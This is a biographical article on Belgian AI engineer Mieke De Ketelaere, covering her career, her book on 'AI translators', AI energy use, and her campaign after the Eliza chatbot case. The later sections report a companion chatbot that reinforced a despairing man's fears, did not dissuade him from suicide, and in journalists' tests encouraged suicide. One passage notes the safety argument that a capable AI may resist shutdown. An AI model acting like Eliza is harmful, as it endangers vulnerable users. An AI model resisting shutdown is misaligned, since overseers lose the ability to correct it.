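# Mieke De Ketelaere: from industry AI engineer to Vlerick adjunct professor

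## Education and work at technology firms and imec, 1992–2023

Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere (born 1970) is a Belgian artificial intelligence (AI) engineer and author. She spent most of her career in the software industry, working on customer data, and then led AI programmes at imec, a non-profit research centre for nanoelectronics and digital technology in Leuven. Since 2021 she has taught part-time as an adjunct professor at Vlerick Business School. She also writes books that explain AI to general readers. She became more widely known in 2023, when the family of a Belgian man who had taken his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot asked her to make the case public. She has since campaigned about the harms of companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant.

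### Two kinds of engineer

De Ketelaere says she did badly at school in everything except mathematics and physics. In *bloom*, a series of interviews with women, she recalls failing so many subjects in her final year that the school advised her against going straight into civil engineering, the course she wanted most. She instead chose electromechanics at an engineering college in Ghent, after ten minutes at an open day, and qualified as an industrial engineer in 1992. On her website she calls the college KIHO, while Vlerick Business School's *Mieke De Ketelaere* calls it Katholieke Hogeschool Sint-Lieven. The college is now part of KU Leuven.

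RTO Innovation Summit's *Meet Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere* credits her with a master's degree "in civil and industrial engineering", a phrase that covers two degrees, one theoretical and one practical. In Belgium, a civil engineer (*burgerlijk ingenieur*) is a university engineer of any branch, with a long grounding in mathematics and theory. The word "civil" once distinguished civilian engineers from military ones and implies no special knowledge of roads or bridges. An industrial engineer (*industrieel ingenieur*) took a more applied engineering course, rather than one in factory management. In Flanders, that course belonged to colleges outside the universities until 2013.

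De Ketelaere finished her theoretical degree in 1994 at the University of Stuttgart, which she reached through Leuven. Her website calls the subject "Technical Cybernetics", the engineering of systems that measure what a machine or process is doing, compare it with what it should be doing, and correct the difference. Vlerick now translates this as "Civil Engineering (Cybernetics and Robotics)". An older Vlerick biography, reproduced in the course directory Coursalytics under *Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere*, has "Master in Engineering (AI and Robotics)". All three names refer to the same degree, but the older Vlerick version makes it sound more like an AI degree than her own does. A second Coursalytics entry, *Geertrui Ketelaere*, adds a robotics thesis at the Fachhochschule in Aalen, a German technical college. This was probably during the Erasmus exchange when, she writes, the German robotics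 industry impressed her.

De Ketelaere first worked with AI in her Stuttgart thesis, "Neural Nets in the Prediction of Energy Consumption". A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its outputs match the examples it receives, so it can learn to forecast energy consumption from past data. Her fellow students worked on IBM 386 computers. She told *bloom* that she wanted a mark of 18 out of 20, concluded that a faster 486 would give her better predictions, and worked nights in a factory to pay for one. The energy that AI itself consumes, which the thesis did not cover, became one of her public subjects much later.

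### The doctorate in Auckland

From Stuttgart she went to New Zealand to start a PhD on AI in medicine. Her website lists the computer science department of the University of Auckland, while Coursalytics lists the Auckland University of Technology. Her website is probably correct, because the Auckland University of Technology only gained university status and its current name in 2000.

The system she built was meant to indicate when doctors should induce labour. She never finished the doctorate, and she has given different reasons for this. In an interview with the business newspaper *De Tijd* on 17 May 2024, she said that doctors would not use the system because it ignored their wish to plan births within their own shifts, and that she refused to adapt it. Her website mentions only a "misalignment between my academic belief and the medical world". In *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021),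 from the data agency MultiMinds, she did not mention Auckland. She said that when she graduated in 1994, AI was going through one of its "winters", periods in which funding and interest dry up, and that she left academia for the software industry as a result.

The newspaper and website versions are compatible, since one is a vaguer form of the other. Her accounts conflict, however, on when the AI winter began. According to her website, AI "was booming" while she did her research, and the winter came only after she had left. In the MultiMinds interview, the winter had already come by 1994 and was her reason for leaving. Most likely, the quarrel with the doctors ended the PhD, the poor state of the field gave her little reason to begin another, and she shortened the story for an audience of marketers. All of this rests on her word, and it is one side of a dispute. A hospital may prefer daytime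 births because more staff are on hand, which is a better reason than the convenience of doctors. Even so, the episode shows how a system can predict well and still go unused if its designer has not considered how the users work.

### Microsoft, SAS and the missing years

De Ketelaere worked at Microsoft from 2003 to 2007 and at SAS Institute, an American maker of statistics and data analysis software, from 2007 to 2019.

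RTO Innovation Summit and Vlerick both list IBM and SAP, the German business software company, beside Microsoft and SAS. Vlerick says De Ketelaere held "leadership roles" at all four, but neither source gives a date, country or job title for IBM or SAP. Her work history on Coursalytics has entries for Microsoft and SAS but not for IBM or SAP, although the biography above it names all four. In the MultiMinds interview she put IBM before Microsoft, so any job there presumably fell between Auckland and 2003. She must also have done part of her PhD in that period, and made at least some of the three backpacking trips around the world that she told *bloom* she took in her twenties.

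Vlerick's phrase "over 30 years' experience in AI" also deserves some caution, because thirty years reaches back to her student days. In *bloom*, she says more modestly that she began in "technical-commercial roles" and returned fully to AI when the field took off again, about ten years before the interview. While she worked at SAS, the company's author profile, *Mieke De Ketelaere*, credited her with over 23 years of "Management and Business Development experience", mainly in marketing. She had studied AI and worked close to it for a long time, but for much of that time she was selling and planning data products rather than building AI systems.

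At Microsoft she was a marketing manager for customer relationship management software, which companies use to record their dealings with each client. She told MultiMinds that management had asked her to join the marketing team and that she had been reluctant, because marketing to her meant branded T-shirts and pens. The data changed her mind, and she came to think that proper analysis of customer records could turn a marketing department from a cost into a source of profit.

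SAS hired her as a business development manager and later made her director of customer intelligence for western Europe. Customer intelligence uses data about customers to predict what each of them will do next. A company records what people buy, click on and complain about. Analysts look for patterns that came before earlier purchases or cancellations, and a model scores current customers by how closely they fit those patterns. The marketing department uses the scores to decide whom to approach and what to offer them. Her example was the web shop, where a visitor's clicks can show whether they are only browsing or ready to buy.

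As director she did little of this analysis herself. In CollabWith's *SAS Director Mieke De Ketelaere Comments on How to use AI* (2018), she described her job as 50% strategic advice to top executives, 30% internal planning and 20% managing her team. She said she also gave "many, many speeches on demystifying artificial intelligence".

Those speeches put her in an awkward position. She told MultiMinds in 2021 that she spent her days finding new ways to "get into customers' heads" and predict their behaviour, then stood on stage in the evening preaching morals about personal data. She didn't mention this conflict to CollabWith in 2018, but she was still a director then and was unlikely to volunteer it. When CollabWith asked which research she would like to do with a professor, she named brainwave analysis and the study of cognitive bias with AI, which suggests that learning how people think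 still appealed to her.

By 2021 she believed the conflict had a technical solution. One method she recommended was federated learning, in which each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, so no central database of personal records is needed. This addresses the objection to collecting data but does much less about her other concern, because a company that has learned to predict its customers' behavior without seeing their records can still use the predictions to steer them.

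In her last months at SAS, she took on her first role in public policy, contributing to the report of AI4Belgium, an expert group that proposed a national AI strategy in March 2019. Vlerick states that the federal government selected her as an AI expert that year, probably referring to this work. The report was a collective work, and her name in it does not show which proposals were hers.

### imec, 2019–2023

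Two months later she moved to imec. She told MultiMinds that AI had reached the point where software and hardware had to be designed together, because an engineer who knows the chip can write an algorithm that suits it, and vice versa. SAS sold software, while at imec she could work with people who did both software and hardware.

Her titles there changed, and later biographies mix them up:

- From May 2019 she led imec's AI programmes, as Program Director AI.
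- From May 2021 she was director of AI strategy at IDLab, an imec research group on internet technology and data science at the universities of Ghent and Antwerp. She held this post part-time, beside her new work at Vlerick and with start-ups.
- A later profile, European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*, has her as strategic advisor at IDLab. She left imec in 2023.

When she arrived, the Flemish government had set aside €30 million to put Flanders among the leaders in AI. In its 2019 special on AI in industry, imec described a programme of basic research, applications in industry, and supporting work on awareness, training and ethics. The research had four aims, in rising order of difficulty: AI systems should help people make complex decisions, make decisions themselves on a device without waiting for a distant data centre, negotiate with other AI systems, and communicate smoothly with humans.

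This plan predated the new programme director, who started in May 2019. Jo De Boeck, imec's chief strategy officer, and imec's partners had been collecting companies' reactions to the programme in April. Imec's magazine published his opening essay on the plan on 13 May. He wrote that AI in business should be about only one thing, value creation, and he saw an opportunity for Europe in small, messy datasets because American and Asian companies already dominated big ones.

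The same special also describes an algorithm that IDLab and Ghent University Hospital built to estimate the risk of premature birth, so that doctors can time a treatment that helps the baby's lungs mature. The doctor and the algorithm each make a prediction. The algorithm shows which data it relied on, and the doctor looks most closely at cases where the two disagree, then decides. Adding doctors' free-text notes to the measurements made the predictions at least ten percent more accurate. The designers had tested the algorithm only on past births. They had given the doctor a role from the start, which her own system in Auckland had lacked. The project was already under way when she joined and is not her work.

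RTO Innovation Summit describes De Ketelaere as responsible for "the development of the AI strategy and roll-out", and Coursalytics lists a coordinating role in the Flemish research programme. Neither source reports results. The work clearly credited to her is public explanation. Imec's *5 AI-for-Industry Myths Debunked* (2021) presents a feature on myths about AI in industry from the trade publication *InformationWeek*, under a picture labelled with her name. She also advised companies on where to automate. In the MultiMinds interview, she recommended first asking whether a system decides about an object or a person, about one individual or a group, and whether its effects are immediate or build up over time. A web shop's recommendations do little harm if they are wrong. A news feed may polarise a society over the years without harming any individual reader, and a program that picks job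 candidates is risky from the first day.

De Ketelaere worked on strategy at imec and talked to the people who would have to use the results of its AI research, but she did not lead that research. Steven Latré has led it since 2022. imec credits him with building IDLab's Antwerp branch up to about 100 people and with more than 150 papers.

### The energy argument

At imec, the issue she took up most firmly was AI's electricity use. On 5 December 2020, she and her colleague Axel Nackaerts published an opinion piece in *De Tijd* whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence eats up too much energy". They called for more efficient systems and an energy label for AI.

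The argument suited their employer, imec, because a label would make low-power AI chips easier to sell. In the 2019 special, imec described researchers designing such chips to run on between a few milliwatts and one watt, while processors in data centres draw hundreds of watts. This interest does not make the proposal wrong, but its main difficulty is measurement. One standard test is enough for refrigerators because they do the same job in every kitchen, whereas an AI system's energy consumption depends on the model, the chips, the length of the answer and how much of the training one chooses to count towards each use. Usually only the company running the system knows these things.

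In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a single ChatGPT query uses about as much electricity as an oven does in one second, and about one-fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, according to The Star's *One ChatGPT query uses same energy as a second of baking* (2025). De Ketelaere questioned the claim on the Belgian station Radio 1, in an item that the broadcaster VRT published on 13 June. She pointed to how fast the use of AI was growing and to the energy needed to train the systems.

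If users ask a billion questions a day and each takes as much energy as an oven uses in one second, the total equals about 11,600 ovens running day and night, plus about 330,000 litres of water a day. Ten billion questions would equal 116,000 ovens. These amounts are not trivial, but they are not alarming for a service of that size, and they do not by themselves refute Altman. Her point about growth holds only if use rises faster than efficiency improves.

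Training is the better objection. It takes a lot of resources before anyone asks the first question, and does so again for each new model. Spread over enough questions, training may add little to each one, so a figure per question makes the total look small even though training is still part of it.

Later research supports her on AI's total energy use. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *AI fast becoming biggest energy consumer* (2025) describes work by the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao, who found that AI was on its way to becoming one of the largest energy users in the digital world. He also found a lack of oversight and transparency, which an energy label would have to overcome too.

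## The first book, the AI translator and teaching at Vlerick, 2019–2022

Four months after she joined imec, De Ketelaere described the role of "AI translator" in an interview that the Belgian business site Bloovi published on 10 September 2019. She defined it as someone who can turn a company's business problem into a task for AI, and called it a profession with a great future. It became the idea she is best known for in business, and she developed it over the next three years, first in a book and then in her teaching.

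She traces the need for translators to a meeting that same year. In *Wanted*, De Ketelaere (2021) describes an hour she and her colleagues spent telling the managers of a Belgian energy supplier about smart meters, customer data and automatic systems. One of the managers then suggested they should perhaps do something about AI as well. De Ketelaere and her colleagues had been talking about AI all along without using the term. Later that day her own team showed her a method that made an AI system more accurate in theory, and she wondered whether any company would find it worth the cost and who might misuse it. In the evening a relative rang, frightened by a debate about AI.

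She may have tidied up her account of the day a little, but the three encounters illustrate three different problems. Managers will have to answer for systems they do not understand, engineers look mainly at technical performance, and citizens worry without knowing whom to ask. She concludes that AI projects fail most often when the technology is being put into use, and less often because of the technology itself. She bases this on experience and gives no figures. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because a company that bought a bad system and a company whose staff misunderstood a good one will both report a failed AI project.

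### *Mens versus machine*

The Flemish publisher Pelckmans brought out *Mens versus machine* ("Human versus machine") in November 2020. In *Podcast Mens versus machine* (2022), from VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise, the business adviser Célina Buyle retold a story she had heard in another podcast, in which De Ketelaere first proposed a book about how plants communicate through scent. The publisher replied that nobody knew her as a writer and that she should start with her own field. The plants ended up in a short part of the last chapter. De Ketelaere gives a more serious account in *my story*, on her website. She writes that she already had the idea of a book on AI, but the first lockdown of 2020 made her ask whether she had thought too much about profit and too little about people and the planet.

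Her aim was to overcome what she described to MultiMinds as "complexity bias". Some people find AI too complicated to deal with, while others expect far too much of it. She wanted everyone to know enough to help decide what society will allow. AI4Belgium, the expert group she had contributed to while at SAS, invited her to present the book online on 11 December 2020. Digital Wallonia's *Mieke De Ketelaere presents her new book ‘Human versus Machine’* (2020) advertised the event to people who wanted to join the debate "without it getting too technical".

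The book has chapters on algorithms, data, hardware, automated decisions and ethics, and each ends with three interviews. One of the interviewees is the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, with whom De Ketelaere later campaigned on chatbots. The hardware chapter is unusual in a book for beginners. Buyle, a former data scientist, admitted that she had never worried much about hardware, and her takeaway from the chapter was the link between hardware and energy use.

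De Ketelaere defines AI as "computer systems that learn, make decisions and carry them out independently." Her example is a cucumber sorter that the Japanese engineer Makoto Koike built for his parents' farm. At harvest time his mother spent at least eight hours a day sorting cucumbers into nine categories. Koike used free software from Google to train a neural network on photographs of cucumbers. The network chose a category for each cucumber, and a machine connected to it moved the cucumber to the right place.

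The publisher's blurb for *Mens versus machine* also lists self-adjusting traffic lights as AI, but many of these follow fixed rules and learn nothing. In a later podcast, Pondering AI's *Challenging AI with Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, De Ketelaere defined AI more narrowly, as only the algorithm that calculates a number. Engineers then add layers around it that turn the number into a decision or limit what the system may do, and she thinks most mistakes arise in these layers. This definition is more useful to a translator. When a bank refuses a customer a loan, for instance, it has combined a score with a cut-off that somebody at the bank chose.

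Pelckmans published a French translation, *Homme versus machine*, in May 2021, and German and English editions the same year. The German title, *Mensch oder Maschine*, still sets human against machine, but the English one, *Wanted: Human-AI Translators*, fits the book better because, according to Buyle, it is really about humans and machines working together.

Paul Van Aelst reviewed the Dutch edition for the Humanistisch Verbond, a Flemish humanist association, on 17 September 2022. He called it an accessible introduction and singled out its case for translators who help engineers talk to lawyers and managers. Buyle also recommended it to beginners, and to entrepreneurs who already know the technology but have thought less about where it can go wrong.

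De Ketelaere's account of AI's limits has dated fastest. She wrote that nearly all AI systems were narrow, meaning good at one task and mostly useless at others. A program could recognise a lion in a picture, but it could not work out that a lion is dangerous on safari and not in a zoo. Today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, make that distinction easily and can also translate and write software. Her warning about context has held up better. She wrote that Koike's machine might not even handle European cucumbers, because they look different from Japanese ones.

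### What a translator does

In *Wanted* she draws the translator at the centre of a circle of technologists, businesses, citizens, sociologists, policymakers and governments. The translator explains engineers' needs to managers, takes citizens' worries to engineers, and helps lawyers understand a system well enough to write rules for it. Her advice to companies comes down to five steps, which include the questions she recommended while at imec:

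1. Define the problem. She told *bloom* that companies concentrate too much on having data and too little on solving a problem. Sometimes the translator has to tell managers that AI is not the best solution.
2. Ask whether the system decides about objects or people.
3. Ask how soon its effects appear.
4. Use these answers to decide how much to automate, and where a person should step in.
5. Plan for correction before the launch, so that the company can change course if the system does harm.

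A web shop's recommender gets through these steps easily. Customers can ignore a bad suggestion, so the shop can automate the whole process.

A personalised news feed may use much the same technique, but the slow polarisation De Ketelaere feared changes the answer at the third step. She would have the company warn its users, as drug makers warn patients about long-term use. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who stops taking a medicine escapes its side effects, while a reader who gives up the feed still lives among people who use it. The harm is also harder to correct, because individual complaints will not reveal a change in society as a whole.

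The book's example for hiring is an experiment at Amazon. As VLAIO's adviser retold it, the company trained a system on past CVs and on which applicants had been hired and done well. In work such as programming, those people were mostly men, and the system gave women's CVs lower scores. A translator who knew both the business and the method could have seen the danger before training began, because a list of successful employees also shows whom the company used to hire. Having a person make the final choice would help only if that person was willing to disagree with the score.

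De Ketelaere's fourth example is a face recognition model that engineers train in Western countries and a company then uses in Asia. She called this a human error, since the business had not given the data scientist the right context. That is fair, but steps two and three would not catch the error, because the model decides about people, with immediate effect, in both places. The translator also has to ask where the company will use the system and whether the training examples resemble the people there. In *bloom*, De Ketelaere called this the most important lesson from her student days and was slightly shocked that it had not reached the outside world.

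She was optimistic about correction in general. When MultiMinds asked whether people should fear AI, as Elon Musk does, she recalled a cartoon of an off switch, with a caption about a man beating AI at the board game Go. She said AI was "just a tool" and "we can switch it off at any time". The interview appeared on 10 March 2021, but the interviewer writes that they met on the day the book came out, so she may have made the remark in November 2020.

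It dates from a time when she saw nearly all AI as narrow. Her own news feed example still counts against it, because a company can switch off a feed at any time but may never see a clear reason to. AI safety researchers also object that a capable system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. In the later Pondering AI interview, De Ketelaere still called AI "just a tool", but added that many users cannot keep their distance from one that seems so human.

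### Who hires a translator?

In 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey had already promoted the "analytics translator", who links a company's managers with its data specialists so that their analysis is useful to the business. The role De Ketelaere described to Bloovi a year later was very close to this. Her book widened it to include speaking for people outside the company and, where necessary, advising the company not to build the system at all. This makes the role more valuable to society, but probably harder to justify to an employer.

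In 2019 De Ketelaere had predicted a great future for AI translators, but when *bloom* asked her whether companies were looking for them, she said that one did not hear of it very often yet. She advised job seekers to try companies that had "already felt the pain", for example by launching a product that turned out to be unethical. A company that had never failed with AI, she said, would not see the need. Prevention is hard to sell because companies don't see the failures that a good translator prevents.

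Demand for an AI translator's skills is easier to find than demand for the job title. Buyle said that her business engineering degree at Ghent had trained her for exactly this role, because students learn enough of each specialism to talk to everyone. Only eight of about two hundred students in her year chose the data track, but by 2022 it had become the second largest. Companies may therefore be hiring translators under other names, such as data analyst or innovation adviser. Buyle spent part of her time making companies' AI plans more realistic. She mentioned firms that had promised customers AI for marketing reasons and then did the work by hand behind the scenes.

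A company with a good translator might also decide that its managers no longer need to understand the systems they are responsible for. De Ketelaere had complained that managers lacked this understanding, and she tried to avoid the risk by asking everyone to learn the basics. She also had a stake in the matter, since explaining AI to companies was a large part of her own work.

By May 2026 her message had changed less than the managers she was addressing. On the business programme Trends Talk she discussed the mistakes companies make when they adopt AI, and said buying licences is the easy part. In 2019 the energy supplier's managers had not recognised AI when they heard about it, whereas many companies now pay for it and then struggle to use it well. One of her current keynotes starts from the claim that only 25% of companies get real value from AI. She attributes this to companies buying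 tools without redesigning the work around them or deciding where people should stay in charge. The speaker agency A-Speakers gives no source for the figure, which would depend heavily on what counts as value.

### Vlerick and the advisory work

Vlerick Business School appointed her adjunct professor in 2021, as she moved to a part-time post at imec. She teaches sustainable, ethical and trustworthy AI on its Masters in Business Analytics & AI and on Take the Lead in AI, an online programme for executives. She told *bloom* that she wants students to look beyond a company's usual departments and become translators who know a little about everything, especially ethics, law and sustainability. She said social skills matter more in the job than technical ones, because a translator has to keep asking questions and read people's reactions correctly.

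In her Pondering AI interview, she gave examples of sustainable AI. A project team can start from a model that someone else has already trained, or prune a neural network by removing the parts that add almost nothing to its accuracy. It can also train the model by day, when solar power is plentiful, rather than at night, when electricity used to be cheaper. She said such methods can easily cut energy use by 40% or 50%. That is believable for a wasteful project, though a team that already works carefully will save less. The best time to train depends on the season and on how much wind power a country has.

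She sums up her ethics with a cake. At present profit is the bottom layer, people come second and the planet is a small topping, and she wants to turn the cake over so that the planet is the base. This works better as an order in which to ask questions than as a literal rule. She says that every use of AI is bad for the planet, so a literal rule would exclude AI altogether, yet she uses ChatGPT every day.

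Vlerick lists her as a guest lecturer at London Business School, Antwerp Management School and three other institutions. She is also a certified information systems auditor, qualified to check a company's computer systems and controls. As a self-employed adviser and speaker, she has mentored start-ups including Polysense and EDGX. She sits on the advisory boards of GLOWI, the construction company Dethier and the Dutch-Flemish digital agency group Springbok. The Belgian magazine *Trends* reported the Springbok appointment in February 2023 as a seat on the board itself, which would be a different role because directors share legal responsibility for a company and advisers normally don't.

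### Advising government

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, appointed De Ketelaere to his Digital Minds, a group of 22 people from business and research who advise the federal government on digital policy. European Science-Media Hub and A-Speakers both date her appointment to 2020, while VLAIO gives 2021. Michel took office only in October 2020, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Mathieu Michel*, and the group first met in June 2021, so 2021 is more likely. An earlier minister, Alexander De Croo, had set up a separate group with almost the same name, according to the Belgian government's *Alexander De Croo launches 'Digital Minds for Belgium'*.

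On 14 November 2022, sixteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she gave the keynote lecture at a workshop in the European Parliament on how the public sees AI. The Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which advises MEPs on new technologies, organised the event. Her lecture was called "Demystifying artificial intelligence", which she had also promised to do in her book.

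## The Eliza case and the complaints against Chai, 2023–2025

In January 2023, two months after her lecture in the European Parliament, De Ketelaere explained ChatGPT on *Terzake*, a current affairs programme on the Flemish broadcaster VRT. She said that people should be able to demand more accountability and transparency from the big technology companies. A man who had heard her emailed her about his son-in-law, who had taken his own life after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot named Eliza.

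De Ketelaere met the man, his wife and their widowed daughter. The family did not want to speak out under their own names and asked her to make the case public. She put them in touch with the newspaper *La Libre Belgique* and sat in on the two-hour interview. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* appeared in La Libre on 28 March 2023, with the pseudonyms Claire for the widow and Pierre for her late husband.

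Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. Over two years he had grown more and more anxious about climate change, withdrawn from his family and come to believe that only technology could help. After his death, Claire read his conversations with Eliza. La Libre reported that the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning and that its answers became possessive and mystical. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through AI. He also shared suicidal thoughts, and, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

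This was the first known case of its kind, and foreign media reported it within days. Mathieu Michel, the state secretary who had appointed De Ketelaere to his Digital Minds, spoke to the family and called the death "a grave precedent".

### How the Chai app worked

Eliza ran on Chai, an app from the small Californian company Chai Research. The fullest description of the app comes from *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), which De Ketelaere and Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, filed some weeks later. They traced each answer to GPT-J, a large language model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. Such a model writes by adding one likely piece of text after another. GPT-J had learned from more than 825 gigabytes of scientific papers, books, film subtitles, internet chat and other material. Nobody had yet trained it to treat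 a person in distress with care, so it could easily continue a despairing conversation in the same tone.

Chai trained its own version of GPT-J for conversation. Users then created characters by giving each bot a name, an opening message, a "memory" of facts and attitudes it should keep, and a "prompt" that set the scene. A "temperature" setting controlled how random the answers were. The app seems to have sent these instructions to the model with every new message, together with earlier parts of the conversation. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had to infer this because Chai did not publish its code.

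Anyone could share a bot with other users, and Chai ranked the most popular bots by engagement and average length of conversation. It also ran a competition that offered a million dollars for the most engaging models, according to Safe AI Companion Collective's *Companionship without privacy*. The app allowed 70 free messages a day and then asked for a subscription of €14 a month.

In October 2022 one of the founders, Thomas Rialan, had told a British newspaper that the app had about 100,000 users a day, most of them teenagers, and handled 300 million messages a month. That is roughly 100 messages per user per day, probably counting the bots' replies. If half of them came from bots, the average user was writing about 50 a day.

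### What she told *La Libre*

The newspaper published an interview with De Ketelaere on the same day as the family's story. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), she said that companies should test a chatbot's effects on people before releasing it, as drug makers do. She wanted information campaigns for doctors, psychologists and the general public. She also wanted the European Union to move chatbots into the "high risk" or "unacceptable" class of its planned AI law, which, as drafted, would have required most of them only to disclose that they were machines.

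The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug keeps its composition after the trial, whereas Chai's users created new characters every day and the company could change the underlying model at any time. A test before launch would therefore not have been enough, but it would still have caught the most obvious fault. De Ketelaere said the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as the word suicide came up, and any tester could have checked that in a few minutes.

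Her technical claims were much weaker. Exclamation marks and phrases such as "Work sucks" seemed to her too human for an ordinary chatbot, and she concluded that someone was "having fun with Pierre" through Eliza. In the same interview she said she had first suspected the developers of typing messages themselves, but had then learned from their online discussions that the rules only allowed them to import pieces of human conversation to make a bot sound more natural.

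Someone who gives a bot sample dialogue affects how it talks to everyone, but takes no part in individual conversations and so cannot toy with a particular user. The phrases she noticed do not show that a developer had imported anything, because a model that has learned from film subtitles and internet chat will write "Work sucks" without being given sample dialogue.

She also said "We are in the dark web", but dark web sites can be reached only with special software, and Chai was in Apple's and Google's app stores. She may have meant that its developers were anonymous and hard to trace, and one of them did go by the name "Pervert Bully". The name reflects badly on the company's choice of contributors, but it is not evidence that any of them had singled out Pierre.

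She also claimed that Eliza lied when it said it remembered earlier conversations, because "a chatbot does not remember". A language model keeps nothing between messages on its own, but an app can store the old text and send it back to the model. Eighteen days later, she and Dewitte wrote in their complaint that Chai's bots did remember what users had told them.

De Ketelaere seems to have corrected herself quickly. At a public debate on 25 May, in *The ethical and legal implications of generative AI chatbots*, she described companion chatbots as a ready-made model that developers then trained further "offline", meaning outside the conversations themselves. Her description no longer included a person behind the screen. Her slides also quoted users who said a companion chatbot had eased their anxiety or helped them get on better with people, although she noted that Chai had been asking users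 for positive posts to impress investors.

The later account is more worrying than the one she gave *La Libre*, because it does not require anyone to have intended harm. Chai earned money from subscriptions and advertising, and its developers rose in the ranking when conversations grew longer. A bot that agrees with a desperate man and tells him it loves him will tend to keep him talking.

### What the case can prove

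Claire told La Libre she was convinced her husband would still be alive without Eliza. A psychiatrist he had occasionally consulted thought so too. Both knew him, so their opinions carry weight, but neither could know what he would have done without the app. About a year before his death, and before he discovered Eliza, Claire had persuaded him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or treat him.

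The VRT journalist Tim Verheyden and the magazine *Knack* had known about the case for weeks. Verheyden (2023), *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, explains why VRT had not reported it. Before a planned interview with the widow, VRT sent the AI expert acting for the family questions about the company and about whether the man had had earlier psychological problems, a psychosis or medication that might affect his behaviour. The expert dismissed these questions as "intrusive" and "sensational" and said that the goal mattered, not the man's case. VRT then withdrew, and was no longer welcome anyway.

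Verheyden does not name the expert, but the description fits De Ketelaere. She had good reason to protect a grieving family, and Claire did later tell *La Libre* about the hospital visit. But anyone who uses a death as evidence for new laws cannot treat questions about its causes as irrelevant. Verheyden concluded that the published excerpts, a very small part of six weeks of conversation, showed at most that the chatbot had not prevented the death.

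The conversations support a little more than that, since *La Libre* read them and also found that Eliza reinforced his fears. They cannot show that he would otherwise have lived. SAICC, the group De Ketelaere helped to found, later wrote in a complaint that the chatbot had "contributed to a suicide". That claim is plausible, but it rests on the family's account and one newspaper's reading of the logs.

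The case for better safeguards does not depend on settling this, because the fault was in the product and other people could reproduce it. Journalists from *De Standaard* created their own bot on Chai and pretended to be depressed. *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), a translation of their article, reports that the bot tried to cheer them up a few times and then encouraged suicide, without ever suggesting that they seek help. Motherboard, the technology section of *Vice*, also got dangerous answers with very little prompting.

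Rialan replied to *De Standaard* that the bots "are meant as friends" and that his very small team was working hard to make the app safe. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that directed users to a helpline. Motherboard tested the app after Chai had announced the warning and still got harmful answers.

### The open letter and SAICC

On 29 March *La Libre* printed an open letter from around fifty academics. Its lead authors were De Ketelaere, Dewitte, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Yves Poullet. They asked for legal safeguards against manipulative AI, public information campaigns and more research into AI's effects on fundamental rights. They argued that people can form a bond with a chatbot even when they know what it is, so telling them they are talking to a machine does not protect them enough. Pierre's case supports this,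 since he had told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up.

De Ketelaere, Dewitte and Smuha then formed the Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC) with Thomas Ghys, who runs a company that audits websites for privacy. They worked without pay. They planned to use existing laws, because the AI Act was still under negotiation and Dewitte did not expect it to be enforced before 2026.

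The group did not fully agree on how far to go. De Ketelaere told the podcast host Nevala that SAICC was "not against" companion chatbots and only wanted them to be safe. In *Companionship without privacy*, however, SAICC concluded that most companion apps were unlawful and urged regulators to ban any that blatantly broke data protection law. Together, these positions would have taken most companion apps off the market until the companies changed them.

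### The two complaints

Dewitte and De Ketelaere signed the first complaint, to the Belgian Data Protection Authority, on 15 April 2023. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. Complaints about large technology companies often go to the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters. Chai had no office in the EU, so the Belgian authority could act by itself. Their main objections were these:

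- **No clear legal basis.** A company must give a lawful reason for each use of personal data. Chai's privacy policy listed several possible reasons together without saying which applied to what, and did not mention that the app processed users' conversations.
- **Children.** Both app stores set a minimum age of 17, but Chai did not check it. In one test a bot carried on a sexual conversation after the user had said he or she was 13.
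- **Advertising.** On 5 April they intercepted the data that the app sent from an iPhone. Advertising companies were receiving the phone's exact location, its battery level and an identifying number, and the app had never obtained valid consent.
- **No assessment of risk.** They found no sign that Chai had studied what its bots might do to users, although the GDPR also covers physical and psychological harm that results from the use of data.

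The evidence on advertising is the most solid because they measured it. They acknowledged that they had tested only one phone in one place and could not see what happened to the data afterwards. The objection about risk is the most closely related to Pierre's death but is harder to prove. Companies do not have to publish their risk assessments, so Chai may have made one even though its privacy policy does not mention it. To find out, the authority would have had to ask Chai for it.

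Dewitte and De Ketelaere wanted the authority to investigate, restrict Chai's use of personal data at least temporarily, and impose a fine. They also asked it to examine how EleutherAI had collected personal data from the internet to train GPT-J, and to seek a common European position. They said they did not want to ban generative AI, whose value they considered beyond dispute.

The second complaint went to the federal economy ministry, FPS Economy, on 3 June. Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) treats the app as an unsafe product. Belgian law requires companies to sell only products that are reasonably safe in foreseeable use, and SAICC argued it was entirely foreseeable that a lonely or unstable person would grow attached to an artificial "friend". SAICC also called the marketing misleading, because Chai offered friendship without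 adequately warning of false, sexual or violent messages.

This argument suits a case about a death better, but the complaint is less well supported. Most of its evidence comes from press reports, and it relies partly on the European Commission's non-binding ethics guidelines for AI. SAICC asked the ministry to open an investigation and the minister to consider measures, without naming any.

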